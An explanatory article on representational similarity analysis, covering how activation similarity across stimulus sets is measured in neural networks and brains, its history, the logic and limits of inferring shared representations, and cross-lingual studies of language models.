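# What activation similarity across stimulus sets shows about representations in neural networks

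## Activation vectors and similarity matrices

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of calculations, and researchers can record the numbers produced at each step. A common way to study these numbers is to give the network a set of inputs and measure how similar the numbers are from one input to another. If an English sentence and its French translation produce nearly the same numbers, researchers may infer that the network represents the sentence's meaning in a form that does not depend on the language. Neuroscientists make the same kind of inference about brains, and they developed much of the method. The strength of the inference depends on exactly what the researchers compared.

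### From a layer to a table of numbers

A network is a chain of functions called layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in these sums. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the network as f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, where the first layer acts on the input, the second acts on the result, and so on up to layer L.

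The term "stimulus", meaning an input, comes from psychology. A layer with d units (or "neurons", by loose analogy with the brain) produces d numbers for each stimulus, which form the stimulus's activation vector at that layer. The vector corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per unit, or to an arrow from the origin to that point. Stacking the vectors for a set of n stimuli as rows gives an n-by-d table, in which each column holds one unit's responses to all the stimuli.

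Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units and do not always produce a single vector per stimulus. Layers that process images often produce a grid of activations, which researchers flatten into one long vector. A language model produces a separate vector for every word or word fragment, so researchers must pick one (often the last) or average them. For several image models, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) used a summary vector from the next-to-last layer because earlier work had found this layer closest to human behaviour. Researchers have to make such choices before measuring similarity, and the choices can affect the score.

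### Three ways to compare two vectors

Take two activation vectors x and y, each with d entries. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two arrows:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / ( √Σ xᵢ² · √Σ yᵢ² )

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two activation vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths.

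Correlation distance starts from the Pearson correlation r, which is the cosine one gets after subtracting from each vector its own mean:

r(x, y) = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / ( √Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · √Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ), and the distance is 1 − r

Here x̄ is the average of the d numbers in x. The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 1 for no correlation, and 2 for perfect anticorrelation (Kriegeskorte, 2009, *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*).

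Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points:

‖x − y‖ = √Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Correlation distance, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree badly. Suppose three units respond (1, 2, 3) to one stimulus and (11, 12, 13) to another. The correlation distance is 0, because the units differ from their mean by the same amounts in both responses. The cosine similarity is about 0.95. The Euclidean distance is about 17.3, which is several times the length of the first vector. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding whether an overall rise in activity counts as a difference.

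### Why two networks need a second-order comparison

Measuring x against y in this way is a direct comparison, which requires both vectors to lie in the same space. The vectors for an English sentence and its translation meet this requirement when they come from the same layer of the same model, because numbers in the same position, such as the seventh in each vector, come from the same unit.

Nothing guarantees this between two networks. Training usually starts from random weights, so a unit's position in its layer is accidental. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers typically treat the numbering of neurons as arbitrary for this reason, though there are exceptions, such as word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". The two layers may also have different numbers of units, in which case the formulas above cannot be applied.

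A small example shows what goes wrong. Two networks, each with a layer of two units, respond to three stimuli as follows.

| Stimulus | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The cosine between A's and B's vectors for cat is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. It is also 0 for dog and for car, so the two networks seem to have nothing in common. A's vector for car is identical to B's vector for cat, so a direct comparison would match car in A with cat in B.

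Now stay inside each network and compare its stimuli with one another. In network A, cat and dog have cosine 0.8, cat and car have 0, and dog and car have 0.6. In network B the three values are 0.8, 0 and 0.6. Both networks therefore have the same similarity matrix:

| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **dog** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **car** | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The matrices match because B's vectors are A's vectors rotated by 90 degrees. A rotation changes the coordinates but preserves every angle and distance, so the Euclidean distances also agree (0.63, 1.41 and 0.89 in both networks). With only two units, the match is visible by eye, because B's second unit has the same activations as A's first, and B's first has those of A's second with the sign reversed. A 30-degree rotation would instead make each of B's units a mixture of A's units. The match would then not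 be visible by eye, but the matrix would still be the same.

Comparing the two matrices rather than the vectors is a second-order comparison. The usual method is to list the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal of each matrix and correlate the two lists. In the example, both lists are 0.8, 0, 0.6, so the correlation is 1. The method omits the diagonal because its entries compare each stimulus with itself and would match in any two networks. The networks can differ in width, because network B's matrix would still be three by three if it had five thousand units. Many researchers fill the matrix with distances instead of similarities and call it a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Both versions record the representational geometry, which is the arrangement of the stimuli relative to one another.

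Rotating the activation space leaves cosine and Euclidean distances unchanged, but it can change correlation distances. Correlation subtracts each vector's mean, which removes the vector's component along the direction in which all units rise equally, and a rotation moves the vectors relative to that direction. *NeuroLens* (2026), which deals with brain recordings from different days, describes the second-order method as unaffected by rotation and therefore usable without shared axes, but this is not strictly true when the method uses correlation distance. For the two toy networks, the correlation distances are 0, 2 and 2 in network A and 0, 0 and 0 in network B. Two units are an extreme case, because any correlation over two numbers is 1 or −1, but correlation distance also depends on the axes in larger layers.

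Another way around the mismatch is to fit a mapping from one space to the other. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) contrasts this approach with second-order comparison. Regression estimates a weight for each feature to predict the responses, whereas the second-order method compares only the dissimilarity structures. This makes the second-order method useful where no direct correspondence between dimensions is available, as between species or types of measurement. Much of its appeal is that the recipe above has no free weights, while a fitted mapping has a great many. Some other measures, such as centered kernel alignment, follow the same second-order logic with a different formula.

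### Where the idea came from

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman set out the logic in 1970, without using neural networks. They asked how a mental representation could resemble an object in the world. The representation of a square should be more similar to that of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light, though nobody supposes that it is itself square. Shepard and Chipman called this kind of match a second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among the representations mirror the relations among the objects, even if no single representation looks like its object.

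They tested the idea on the shapes of American states. According to Tversky's (1979) summary, when people judged how alike the states were in shape from the names alone, their judgements closely resembled those made from outline drawings. People who saw only the names had to rely on memory, so memory had apparently preserved the similarities among the shapes. The experimenters learned this without knowing anything about the form the memories took.

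Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, built the principle into a theory of vision. In this theory, a small number of modules each respond to one reference shape and, less strongly, to similar shapes. Their responses to an object are effectively an activation vector, which places the object in a low-dimensional space where distances reflect similarities among the objects themselves. The theory does not require the brain to reconstruct an object's geometry or break it into parts.

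The same year the method reached artificial networks, by way of a quarrel in philosophy. Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are points in a network's activation space and that nearby points have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could then say when two people share a concept, since their spaces might have different axes and different numbers of them. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the axes do not matter. One should compute the Euclidean distance between every pair of stimuli in each network and correlate the two sets of distances. (A longer journal article followed in 2000.)

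Laakso and Cottrell tried this method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples, measured as light intensities at different wavelengths, into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the measurements in four different codes, which Laakso and Cottrell likened to species with different sense organs. Among networks with three hidden units, those that learned from the same code but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks that learned from different codes were above 0.8 for three of the four codes. In a second experiment, the hidden layer had between three and ten units, and the average correlation between networks of different widths was 0.934.

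The comparison across widths is more convincing than the comparison across input codes. Two of the three codes that agreed so well were themselves almost perfectly correlated, and the third correlated with both at about 0.6, so part of the agreement between "species" was already present in the inputs. In the comparison across widths, distances in the hidden layer correlated with distances among the inputs at only 0.232, so the networks had not simply copied the input. The fourth code numbered the samples in sequence. In the second experiment, networks that used it correlated with the others at only about 0.3, although they had learned the same colour labels. Laakso and Cottrell thought the shorter training was the likely cause.

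Ten years later, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, gave the method its present name, usually shortened to RSA, and brought it into neuroscience. Neuroscientists face a harder version of the same correspondence problem. They may have a computer model made of units, recordings from single cells in a monkey, and human brain scans that measure blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. No one knows which unit corresponds to which cell or block. Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed computing a dissimilarity matrix from each source and comparing the matrices. They demonstrated this on human brain scans, relating two visual regions to computational models of widely varying complexity.

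### Humans and monkeys look at the same pictures

The best-known early demonstration is a companion study that appeared a month later, *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*. In it, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) asked whether humans and monkeys represent objects alike in inferior temporal cortex, a region late in the visual pathway that responds to whole objects. They point out that neurons cannot be matched exactly even between two humans, who have different numbers of them.

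Two monkeys and four humans saw the same 92 photographs of isolated objects (faces, bodies, animals, plants and artefacts). In the monkeys, electrodes recorded 674 cells, one at a time, while a new picture appeared every 105 milliseconds. The humans saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, with long gaps between pictures, during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. The analysis used the 316 voxels, or blocks of tissue, that had responded most strongly to pictures in separate data. Each picture therefore had an activation vector of 674 firing rates in the monkeys and one of 316 voxel responses in each human scanning session. The researchers calculated the correlation distance for each of the 4,186 pairs of pictures, averaged the human matrices over sessions and people, and then correlated the monkey distances with the human ones.

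The correlation between the two species' distances was 0.49. When the picture labels were shuffled 10,000 times, the probability of getting this correlation by chance was below 0.0001. Shuffling labels is the right test because the 4,186 distances are not independent. Each picture contributes to 91 of them, and shuffling preserves that dependence. In both species the pictures fell into two main clusters, animate and inanimate, with faces and bodies forming smaller clusters among the animate ones.

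A correlation of 0.49 means that the distances in one species account for about a quarter of the variation in the other (0.49² ≈ 0.24). Noise in both recordings must have lowered the correlation, and with 92 pictures to show, the estimate for any single one was rough. The shared categories don't explain the whole correlation, since it was still 0.51 among animate objects alone and 0.20 among inanimate ones. It disappeared among human faces (−0.05), though with 12 pictures and 66 pairs that test had little power.

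Kriegeskorte and colleagues also compared two regions of the human brain, inferior temporal cortex and the early visual cortex that handles simpler features, and found a correlation of 0.38. Yet early visual cortex showed almost no division between animate and inanimate objects. They suggest that the two regions share information about visual shape, and that inferior temporal cortex adds the categories. If so, two matrices can correlate moderately even when the most conspicuous feature of one is nearly absent from the other. The case for a common code in humans and monkeys therefore rests at least as much on the matching clusters and the within-category results as on the overall correlation between the two species. The case is stronger because a range of simple image models, some working from colour and outline, did not reproduce the clusters.

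### Three uses

Researchers have since used these tools in three main ways. The first is to give one model two stimulus sets, such as sentences and their translations, or photographs and drawings of the same objects. Usually each item in one set has a partner in the other. Because all the vectors come from the same layer, researchers can compare them directly and test whether partners are closer together than unpaired items. They can also make a second-order comparison by computing a similarity matrix for each set and comparing the two matrices.

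The second use, which Laakso and Cottrell had in mind, is to compare two models on one stimulus set. The models may differ in starting weights, size, training data or overall design, and the researcher wants to know whether they arrange the stimuli in the same way.

In the third kind of comparison, a model and a brain receive the same stimulus set. For example, *Local learning is all you need* (2026) used 515 photographs that every participant in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large fMRI collection, had seen. It built one matrix for each person and brain region, each covering 132,355 pairs of photographs, and compared these with matrices from artificial networks. The model doesn't have to work from pixels. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) tested vectors representing written captions of the pictures, as well as vectors from the images,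 against brain responses and people's own similarity judgements.

Both studies report a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score a model could reasonably reach given differences between people and noise in the scanner. The lower estimate comes from correlating each person's matrix with the average matrix of everyone else. A score of 0.3 is good if the ceiling is 0.35, but it leaves most of the shared structure unexplained if the ceiling is 0.8.

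A similarity matrix measured in the brain can also be used as a target for training an artificial network. For *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019), researchers recorded firing rates in monkey primary visual cortex, computed the cosine between the responses to each pair of images, and averaged the resulting matrices over ten sessions. During training, they computed the artificial network's own matrix for the same image pairs and used the averaged brain matrix as the teaching signal. Any resemblance between such a network and the brain is therefore partly a result of its training.

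## The argument from similar activations to shared structure

Suppose a researcher gives a language model 200 English sentences and their French translations. In one layer, the activation vectors of a sentence and its translation are closer together than those of unrelated sentences. The researcher concludes that the layer represents meaning in a form common to English and French. That conclusion depends on several assumptions as well as the measurement. The argument runs as follows, where P is the property that paired stimuli share (here, meaning).

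1. The similarities among a layer's activation vectors reflect which differences between stimuli the layer preserves.
2. The two stimulus sets share property P, item by item, and differ in surface form.
3. Partners have more similar activation vectors than non-partners.
4. No rival explanation predicts this result equally well.

Conclusion: the layer encodes P, or something correlated with P, in a form common to both sets.

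Only premise 3 is a measurement. Premise 1 concerns the method, and premise 2 concerns how the researcher built the sets. Premise 4 is the hardest to defend because it is a judgement about everything else that might have produced the result.

### What the distances reflect

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, treat the matrix of distances as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate the idea with a hypothetical experiment in which researchers record from two brain areas while someone looks at thirty ripe apples and thirty unripe ones. In one area, responses to a ripe and an unripe apple differ no more than responses to two ripe apples, so the area's activity does not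 seem to depend on ripeness. In the other area, responses differ strongly between the ripe and unripe groups but hardly at all within each group, so activity there depends on ripeness and little else about the apples.

This reading can fail if the similarity measure ignores a difference that the layer preserves. For instance, if a layer encoded image brightness by raising all its activations by the same amount, a matrix of correlation distances would not reflect brightness.

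*Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (2026), a brain-recording study, states the method's basic assumption that stimuli with similar content should produce similar responses. This assumption does not support the inference researchers usually make, from similar responses to similar content. A layer that produced the same vector for every input would satisfy the assumption even though it represented nothing.

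"Preserves" has a precise meaning in information theory. Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of a response r to a feature s as

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Here H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature before observing the response, and I(s; r) is the amount by which the response reduces it. Sensitivity is 0 if the response carries no information about the feature and 1 if it fully determines the feature. Information about the input cannot increase along a chain of processing steps. The pixels of a photograph therefore already contain any information a later layer has about whether a cat is present.

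Encoding in this bare sense is easy to achieve, so the conclusion includes the words "in a form common to both sets". Pohl and colleagues point out that a sophisticated enough statistical model can recover an object's category from early visual areas. Later stages can rearrange the information they receive. In inferior temporal cortex, for example, responses vary with the object's category and much less with incidental features such as orientation.

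### What partners share

Premise 2 requires that partners share P while non-partners do not, and that partners resemble each other on the surface no more than non-partners do. Translations often fail the second condition. An English sentence about a president's visit to Berlin in 1989 shares "Berlin" and "1989" with its French version, and probably has a similar length. A layer that responded only to strings of characters would place the two close together.

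A researcher's label for P can also be too narrow. Translations share a topic as well as a meaning, so a layer that only sorted sentences into sport, cooking and politics would give partners similar activations without representing the rest of their meaning. Two sentences that give opposite results for the same football match are therefore better non-partners than two unrelated sentences.

For premise 3, the unmatched baseline matters more than the raw score. An average cosine of 0.9 between translations is weak evidence for it if unrelated sentences average 0.88. "A common form" is also a weaker claim in a second-order comparison than in a direct one, because the English sentences can be arranged in the same way as the French ones and still lie far from them in activation space.

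### How much the rivals matter

Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers often get the logic of such results backwards. If a model does what people do, it should correlate with human data. Researchers who infer from the correlation that the model does what people do are affirming the consequent, which is a fallacy because a model might correlate with human data for other reasons.

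This is plainly right as a point about deduction, but most scientific inference is not deductive, and Guest and Martin say they do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. A successful prediction can make a hypothesis more probable without proving it. The size of the increase depends on how well rival hypotheses predicted the same result.

Suppose that only two hypotheses are in play and that they start out equally probable. Either the layer encodes meaning, or it encodes only surface features such as shared words. If it encodes meaning, the researcher expects partners to beat non-partners with a probability of 0.9. If it encodes only surface features, the probability is still 0.6, because the translations share so many names and numbers. Once the result comes in, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the layer encodes meaning:

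(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The experiment has raised the researcher's probability for the hypothesis about meaning only from 0.50 to 0.60. Suppose the researcher removes sentences with shared names, numbers and look-alike words and balances the lengths, so that a layer encoding only surface features would produce the result with a probability of 0.05. The same result would then raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.95. The hypothesis predicts the result no better than before, so the improvement comes entirely from making the result less likely if the layer encodes only surface features.

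The final probability also depends on the initial one. A researcher who initially gave the hypothesis about meaning a probability of only 0.2 would end at 0.27 with the poorly matched sentences and at 0.82 with the well matched ones.

Matching the stimuli more closely on surface features does not rule out a rival hypothesis that predicts the result as well as P does. For example, a third hypothesis, that the layer encodes only topic, might also predict the result with a probability of 0.9. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, meaning and topic each end at about 0.49, and surface features at 0.03. The researcher can be 97% sure that the layer encodes either meaning or topic, but cannot tell which. The conclusion therefore includes the phrase "or something correlated with P". Repeating the experiment with more sentences of the same kind would not separate the two, because the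 topic hypothesis would predict the new result too.

To separate two correlated features, a researcher has to hold one fixed and vary the other. Pohl and colleagues describe a species of apple in which the red ones tend to be ripe. Suppose that 40 of 50 ripe apples are red, 40 of 50 unripe apples are green, and a neuron responds to colour alone. Its sensitivity to ripeness is about 0.28, although ripeness has no effect on it. But the neuron responds identically to ripe and unripe apples of the same colour, so its conditional sensitivity, which measures the information about ripeness that remains once the colour is known, is zero. If every ripe apple had been red and every unripe one green, its sensitivity to ripeness would have been 1, and a researcher could not have separated the two features because there would have been no unripe red apples or ripe green ones to test.

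Nobody knows the true value of a similarity score like 0.6, but researchers can test how well a surface feature accounts for a result by building a similarity matrix from that feature. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of such methods in brain imaging, describes an experiment with unfamiliar shapes and the lateral occipital complex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Similarities among the brain responses matched people's judgements of how alike the shapes looked better than they matched a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the images. This counts against pixel similarity as the explanation, but leaves open other surface features that a pixel comparison does not capture, such as the curvature of the outlines.

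### Conclusions of increasing strength

"The two sets have similar representations" can mean several things, some of which need far more evidence than others. The table lists these meanings from weakest to strongest, using the translations as the example.

| Conclusion | What it means for the translations | Further evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical dependence | Similarity varies with the pairing of the sentences by more than chance | A permutation test |
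| Shared geometry on these stimuli | The 200 English sentences and their translations have similar arrangements | A suitable measure and an unmatched baseline |
| Encoding of P | Meaning accounts for the arrangement, and shared words or topic do not | Stimuli that separate meaning from its correlates |
| Generalisation | The same holds for other sentences | New sentences of other kinds, on other topics |
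| Structure due to learning | Training produced the arrangement | An untrained control |
| Structure the network uses | The arrangement affects what the model writes | Changes to the activations and a record of their effects |
| The same mechanism | The model works out meaning by the same steps in both languages | Evidence about the steps themselves |

The order reflects how much evidence each conclusion usually requires, but a stronger conclusion does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a network can use structure it did not learn if its last layer learns to read an arrangement that random weights in an earlier layer happened to produce.

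Pohl and colleagues draw some of the same distinctions for brains. Besides sensitivity, they ask whether a response is specific to a feature (most of its variation comes from that feature), invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that later processes use the information. They regard these as separate findings that researchers may establish in any order. Similarity matrices provide evidence about sensitivity and invariance. They provide less evidence about specificity, because researchers usually average over repeated presentations of each stimulus, which removes the variation that the stimulus does not explain. Whether a response is functional is a causal question that recordings cannot settle without an intervention on the activity.

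Researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from similar activations than the similarity alone supports. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 2016 study in which Cichy and colleagues compared similarity matrices from an object-recognition network with human brain recordings. They concluded that hierarchies of visual representations emerge in the brain because of the demands of categorising objects. A match between matrices cannot by itself establish this causal claim. The paper also quotes a 2015 review in which Kriegeskorte called the representations in such networks highly similar to those in inferior temporal cortex. This seems a less serious case, since Kriegeskorte says in the same passage that the networks' learning algorithms may differ from the brain's.

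The conclusion in the last row is the hardest to establish. Guest and Martin compare two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both show the time, but opening one doesn't reveal how the other works. The comparison is a little unfair to similarity analysis, which uses internal activity as well as outward behaviour. Even so, Dujmović and colleagues built networks that relied on quite different features of their inputs and still had closely matching matrices. They recommend that researchers describe a high score as similarity of representational geometry, avoid unqualified claims of similarity, and say which differences between the systems remain possible.

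### Why low similarity is weak evidence of absence

In a hypothetical layer with two units, the first has the value 10 for any English sentence and −10 for any French one. The second has the value 1 if the sentence says the dog is asleep and −1 if it says the dog is awake. The English sentence "the dog is asleep" has the activation vector (10, 1), and its French translation has (−10, 1). Their cosine is −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite directions. The English sentence "the dog is awake" has the vector (10, −1), and its cosine with "the dog is asleep" is 0.98, even though the two sentences contradict each other.

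The second unit encodes the meaning exactly in both languages, and a later layer could read it with a single weight, even though on these scores the layer seems to represent only which language a sentence is in. The comparison with non-partners gives a hint of this, because an English sentence and the French sentence with the opposite meaning have a cosine of −1, slightly lower than the −0.98 for translations. But a gap of 0.02 could easily disappear in a real layer with thousands of units. A second-order comparison would do better. With more sentences and a range of values on the second unit, the Euclidean distances among the English sentences would equal those among their translations, because the French vectors are the English ones shifted along one axis.

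The measure may also miss a relation between a feature and a response because of the relation's shape. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a U-shaped relation, in which the response is high at both ends of the feature's range and low in the middle. The response carries a great deal of information about the feature, but the correlation between them is zero. Decoding models, which researchers train to predict a feature from activations, have a similar limitation. A model that is too simple or has too little training data recovers less information than the activations contain, so its performance sets only a lower bound on sensitivity.

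A layer may also encode P separately for each stimulus set. Pohl and colleagues regard it as excellent evidence that a brain area represents location if the area responds to an event's location whether a person sees or hears the event. They find the opposite result hard to interpret, because vision and hearing may each have their own representation of location. A language model could likewise represent the meaning of English and French sentences in different units. Low similarity would then be evidence against a common form, but not against the encoding of meaning.

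Failure to find the expected similarity can be weak evidence that a layer does not encode meaning. Using the earlier probabilities, suppose that partners in the well-matched sentences turn out no more similar than non-partners. If a layer that encodes meaning would produce the expected result nine times in ten, this failure is strong evidence and lowers the probability that the layer encodes meaning from 0.5 to about 0.10. But the figure of 0.9 assumes that the layer encodes meaning in a form that the measure can detect. If allowing for other forms reduces that figure to 0.4, the failure lowers the probability that the layer encodes meaning only to 0.39, whereas a success would still have raised it to 0.89.

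Some asymmetry between matches and mismatches is therefore justified, but not a complete one, because if a match makes a hypothesis more probable, a mismatch has to make it less probable, if only slightly. Guest and Martin complain that researchers count a match with human data as evidence that a network works as people do, but treat a mismatch as a reason to adjust the network. Their example of a mismatch is a network that labels a clear picture of a panda as a gibbon after changes too small for people to see.

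The same caution applies to claims of invariance, which rest on not finding a difference. A researcher who says that a layer's response to meaning doesn't depend on language at all has to show that the measure would have detected an effect of language if there had been one.

### Whether geometry is content

Philosophers disagree about whether two systems that share a geometry represent the same things, even when nobody doubts the measurements. On Churchland's view, what a state represents depends on its position relative to the system's other states. A state represents cats partly because it lies near the state for dogs and far from the state for cars. Dujmović and colleagues call this holism and connect it with Edelman's theory of vision and with the linguist J. R. Firth's idea that a word's meaning shows in the words it appears with. They also cite Piantadosi and Hill, who argued in 2022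 that large language models capture important aspects of meaning, provided that meaning arises from relations among internal states. A thorough holist would say that two systems with the same geometry have the same representations by definition.

This view no longer faces the objection that two networks may have different axes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Churchland, who cited Laakso and Cottrell's work, with answering it. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had answered the wrong question. Each axis of what they call a semantic space stands for a property, such as nose width in a space of faces, whereas each axis of a neural space stands for one neuron's activity. Comparing neural spaces might show that two brains are in similar states, but it would take a further argument to show that those states have similar meanings.

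Fodor and Lepore start from the point that things are always similar in some respect. If one axis in the space of faces stood for the owner's weight instead of the width of the nose, nearness in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. The distances therefore have meaning only if the axes do, and the axes must get their meaning from something other than the distances. As Fodor and Lepore read him, Churchland had come to accept that it comes from causal relations to the world. But if an axis represents redness because red things cause activity along it, they ask why the representation of dogs should not get its content from dogs in the same way, which would make position in the space unnecessary.

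This seems to damage Churchland's own picture, which labels the axes, more than second-order comparison, which does not depend on what the axes stand for. But second-order comparison faces another form of the difficulty, because a similarity matrix contains only numbers. The values 0.8, 0 and 0.6 that earlier described cat, dog and car could equally describe three musical notes. Researchers know that a row belongs to the cat through its relation to the world, since they showed the network a cat. The relations among three items clearly do not settle which item is which. A holist could answer that in a rich enough geometry they might, because very few other sets of ten thousand things would fit the same ten thousand rows.

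Differences in belief also make it hard to tell whether two people share a concept. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also ranks things by how animate they are, and considers rocks more animate than turtles. Their agreement on the other three axes does not settle whether they share a concept of rock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Calvo Garzón (2003) similarly objected that two people can know such different things about their grandmothers that their activation patterns for "grandmother" would be far apart, although both have the concept. The encyclopedia describes this as a deep problem for any theory that defines meaning by functional relations between brain states, and does not resolve it. It also notes that most defenders of similarity-based meaning reject some of Fodor and Lepore's requirements for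 a theory, such as deriving a sentence's truth conditions from the meanings of its parts.

Some of these defenders also relate internal structure to structure in the world. Townsend (2023) lists Churchland, O'Brien and Opie as proponents of structural-resemblance accounts, on which relations among internal states correspond to relations among the things they represent. Shepard and Chipman's work on the shapes of American states fits this description, because they compared people's judgements with the shapes themselves. This kind of resemblance requires two internal geometries to correspond to the same external structure as well as to each other.

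The opposing view, externalism, holds that content depends on a state's relations to things in the world. Dujmović and colleagues believe that most neuroscientists and psychologists implicitly accept it, because they want to know, for example, whether the visual system identifies objects by their shape or by how their surfaces reflect light. Two systems could differ in this respect and still have the same geometry. Dujmović and colleagues' results are also a problem for holists, because two systems can match closely on one set of stimuli and poorly on another. A holist who accepted matching matrices as proof of shared meaning in the 200 translations would still have to ask whether the match held for other sentences. An externalist would also want to know whether the layer's activity depended on what the sentences were about or on some pattern in the text that correlated with it.

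## How matched stimulus sets isolate a property

A sentence's meaning, length, spelling and grammar can all affect its activation vector, and the vector alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers separate these influences by building matched sets of stimuli. Each item in one set has a partner in the other that shares the property of interest and differs in as much else as possible. For example, a photograph and a line drawing of the same chair share an object and its outline, but differ in colour and texture. If a layer responds to both in much the same way, its response can't depend mainly on colour and texture.

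The non-partners in a study of translations are a control, like the patients in a drug trial who do not take the drug. A trial includes those patients because some people recover without the drug.

### Subtracting the unmatched baseline

Take n English sentences x₁ … xₙ and their French translations y₁ … yₙ. Computing the similarity s between every English and every French sentence gives an n-by-n table with the partners on its diagonal. The quantity of interest is the average on the diagonal minus the average everywhere else:

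gap = (1/n) Σ s(xᵢ, yᵢ) − (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ s(xᵢ, yⱼ), where the second sum runs over all i ≠ j

The average over partners and the average over non-partners give every sentence the same weight, so subtracting one from the other removes whatever makes a particular sentence similar to everything. Suppose each similarity is the sum of a constant c, an amount aᵢ for the English sentence, an amount bⱼ for the French one, and an extra g if the two are partners. Both averages then contain c plus the mean of the a's plus the mean of the b's, and the gap between them is exactly g. Real similarities are only roughly additive, but removing the constant is reason enough to subtract, since it can be large when a model's activation vectors all point in a similar direction (anisotropy), as they do in many language models.

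In two hypothetical models, A and B, translation pairs have average cosine similarities of 0.82 and 0.55, and non-translation pairs have averages of 0.78 and 0.20, respectively. Translation pairs are more similar in model A, but the gap between translation and non-translation pairs is only 0.04, compared with 0.35 in model B. On these averages, model B gives stronger evidence that the layer responds to something translations share.

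The spread across items can reverse that conclusion. Each sentence's gap is its similarity to its own partner minus its average similarity to non-partners. If these gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20 in model A, only about 58% of sentences are closer to their partner than to the average non-partner. If the standard deviation is 0.02, about 98% are. In model B, a standard deviation of 0.35 gives about 84%, so model A could separate partners from non-partners more reliably despite its small average gap. Researchers should therefore report the spread as well as the two averages.

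Some researchers divide instead of subtracting. In *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) divided the average cosine between matched items in two languages by the average cosine between different items in the non-English language. With the averages above, division gives 1.05 and 2.75 for the invented models. Ratios become unstable when the baseline is close to zero. For example, averages of 0.06 and 0.02 give a ratio of 3, though the gap is 0.04, the same as in model A.

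Gao and colleagues' baseline is demanding because two items in the same language already have the language in common. But it is also lenient, because partners contained the same English passage word for word. The items were reading-comprehension problems in which only the question changed language. A high ratio could therefore come from the shared passage as well as from the meaning of the question.

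### English and Chinese sentences

The best-known recent experiment of this kind is in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The title refers to a theory that one region of the human brain combines information about meaning from different senses. Wu and colleagues proposed that language models likewise give similar internal representations to inputs with similar meanings, whatever their language or format.

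The researchers used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and four models with seven or eight billion parameters each. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English text, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more balanced mix of languages. Because the models tend to switch to their dominant language once a sentence is complete, the researchers added "This represents" after each English sentence and the Chinese equivalent after each Chinese one. They then recorded the vector for the last token (a word or word fragment) at every layer. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text.

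The added words make the baseline especially important. Within each language, every vector comes from the same final word, which could make even unrelated sentences look alike. At each layer, Wu and colleagues computed the average cosine for randomly chosen non-matching sentences and subtracted it. If they had subtracted the same value at every layer, a layer where all vectors were similar would have looked like one where translations converge.

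The raw cosine between translations was high. After the subtraction, translations were still more similar than non-partners, and the gap was widest in the middle layers. This was also true of BLOOM, so the pattern doesn't require a dominant language. (Wu and colleagues also altered the activations to see whether the models' outputs changed accordingly.)

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, found the same pattern with different sentences and, except for Llama-3, different models. They compared English with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian in three models, using 1,000 sentences per language. The gap between translations and non-translations was again widest in the middle layers. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, Dutch and Italian sentences lay close to English ones even in the first and last layers, while Japanese and Korean sentences did not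 fully merge with English ones even in the middle layers. The degree to which the models represent sentences in a common form therefore seems to vary by language.

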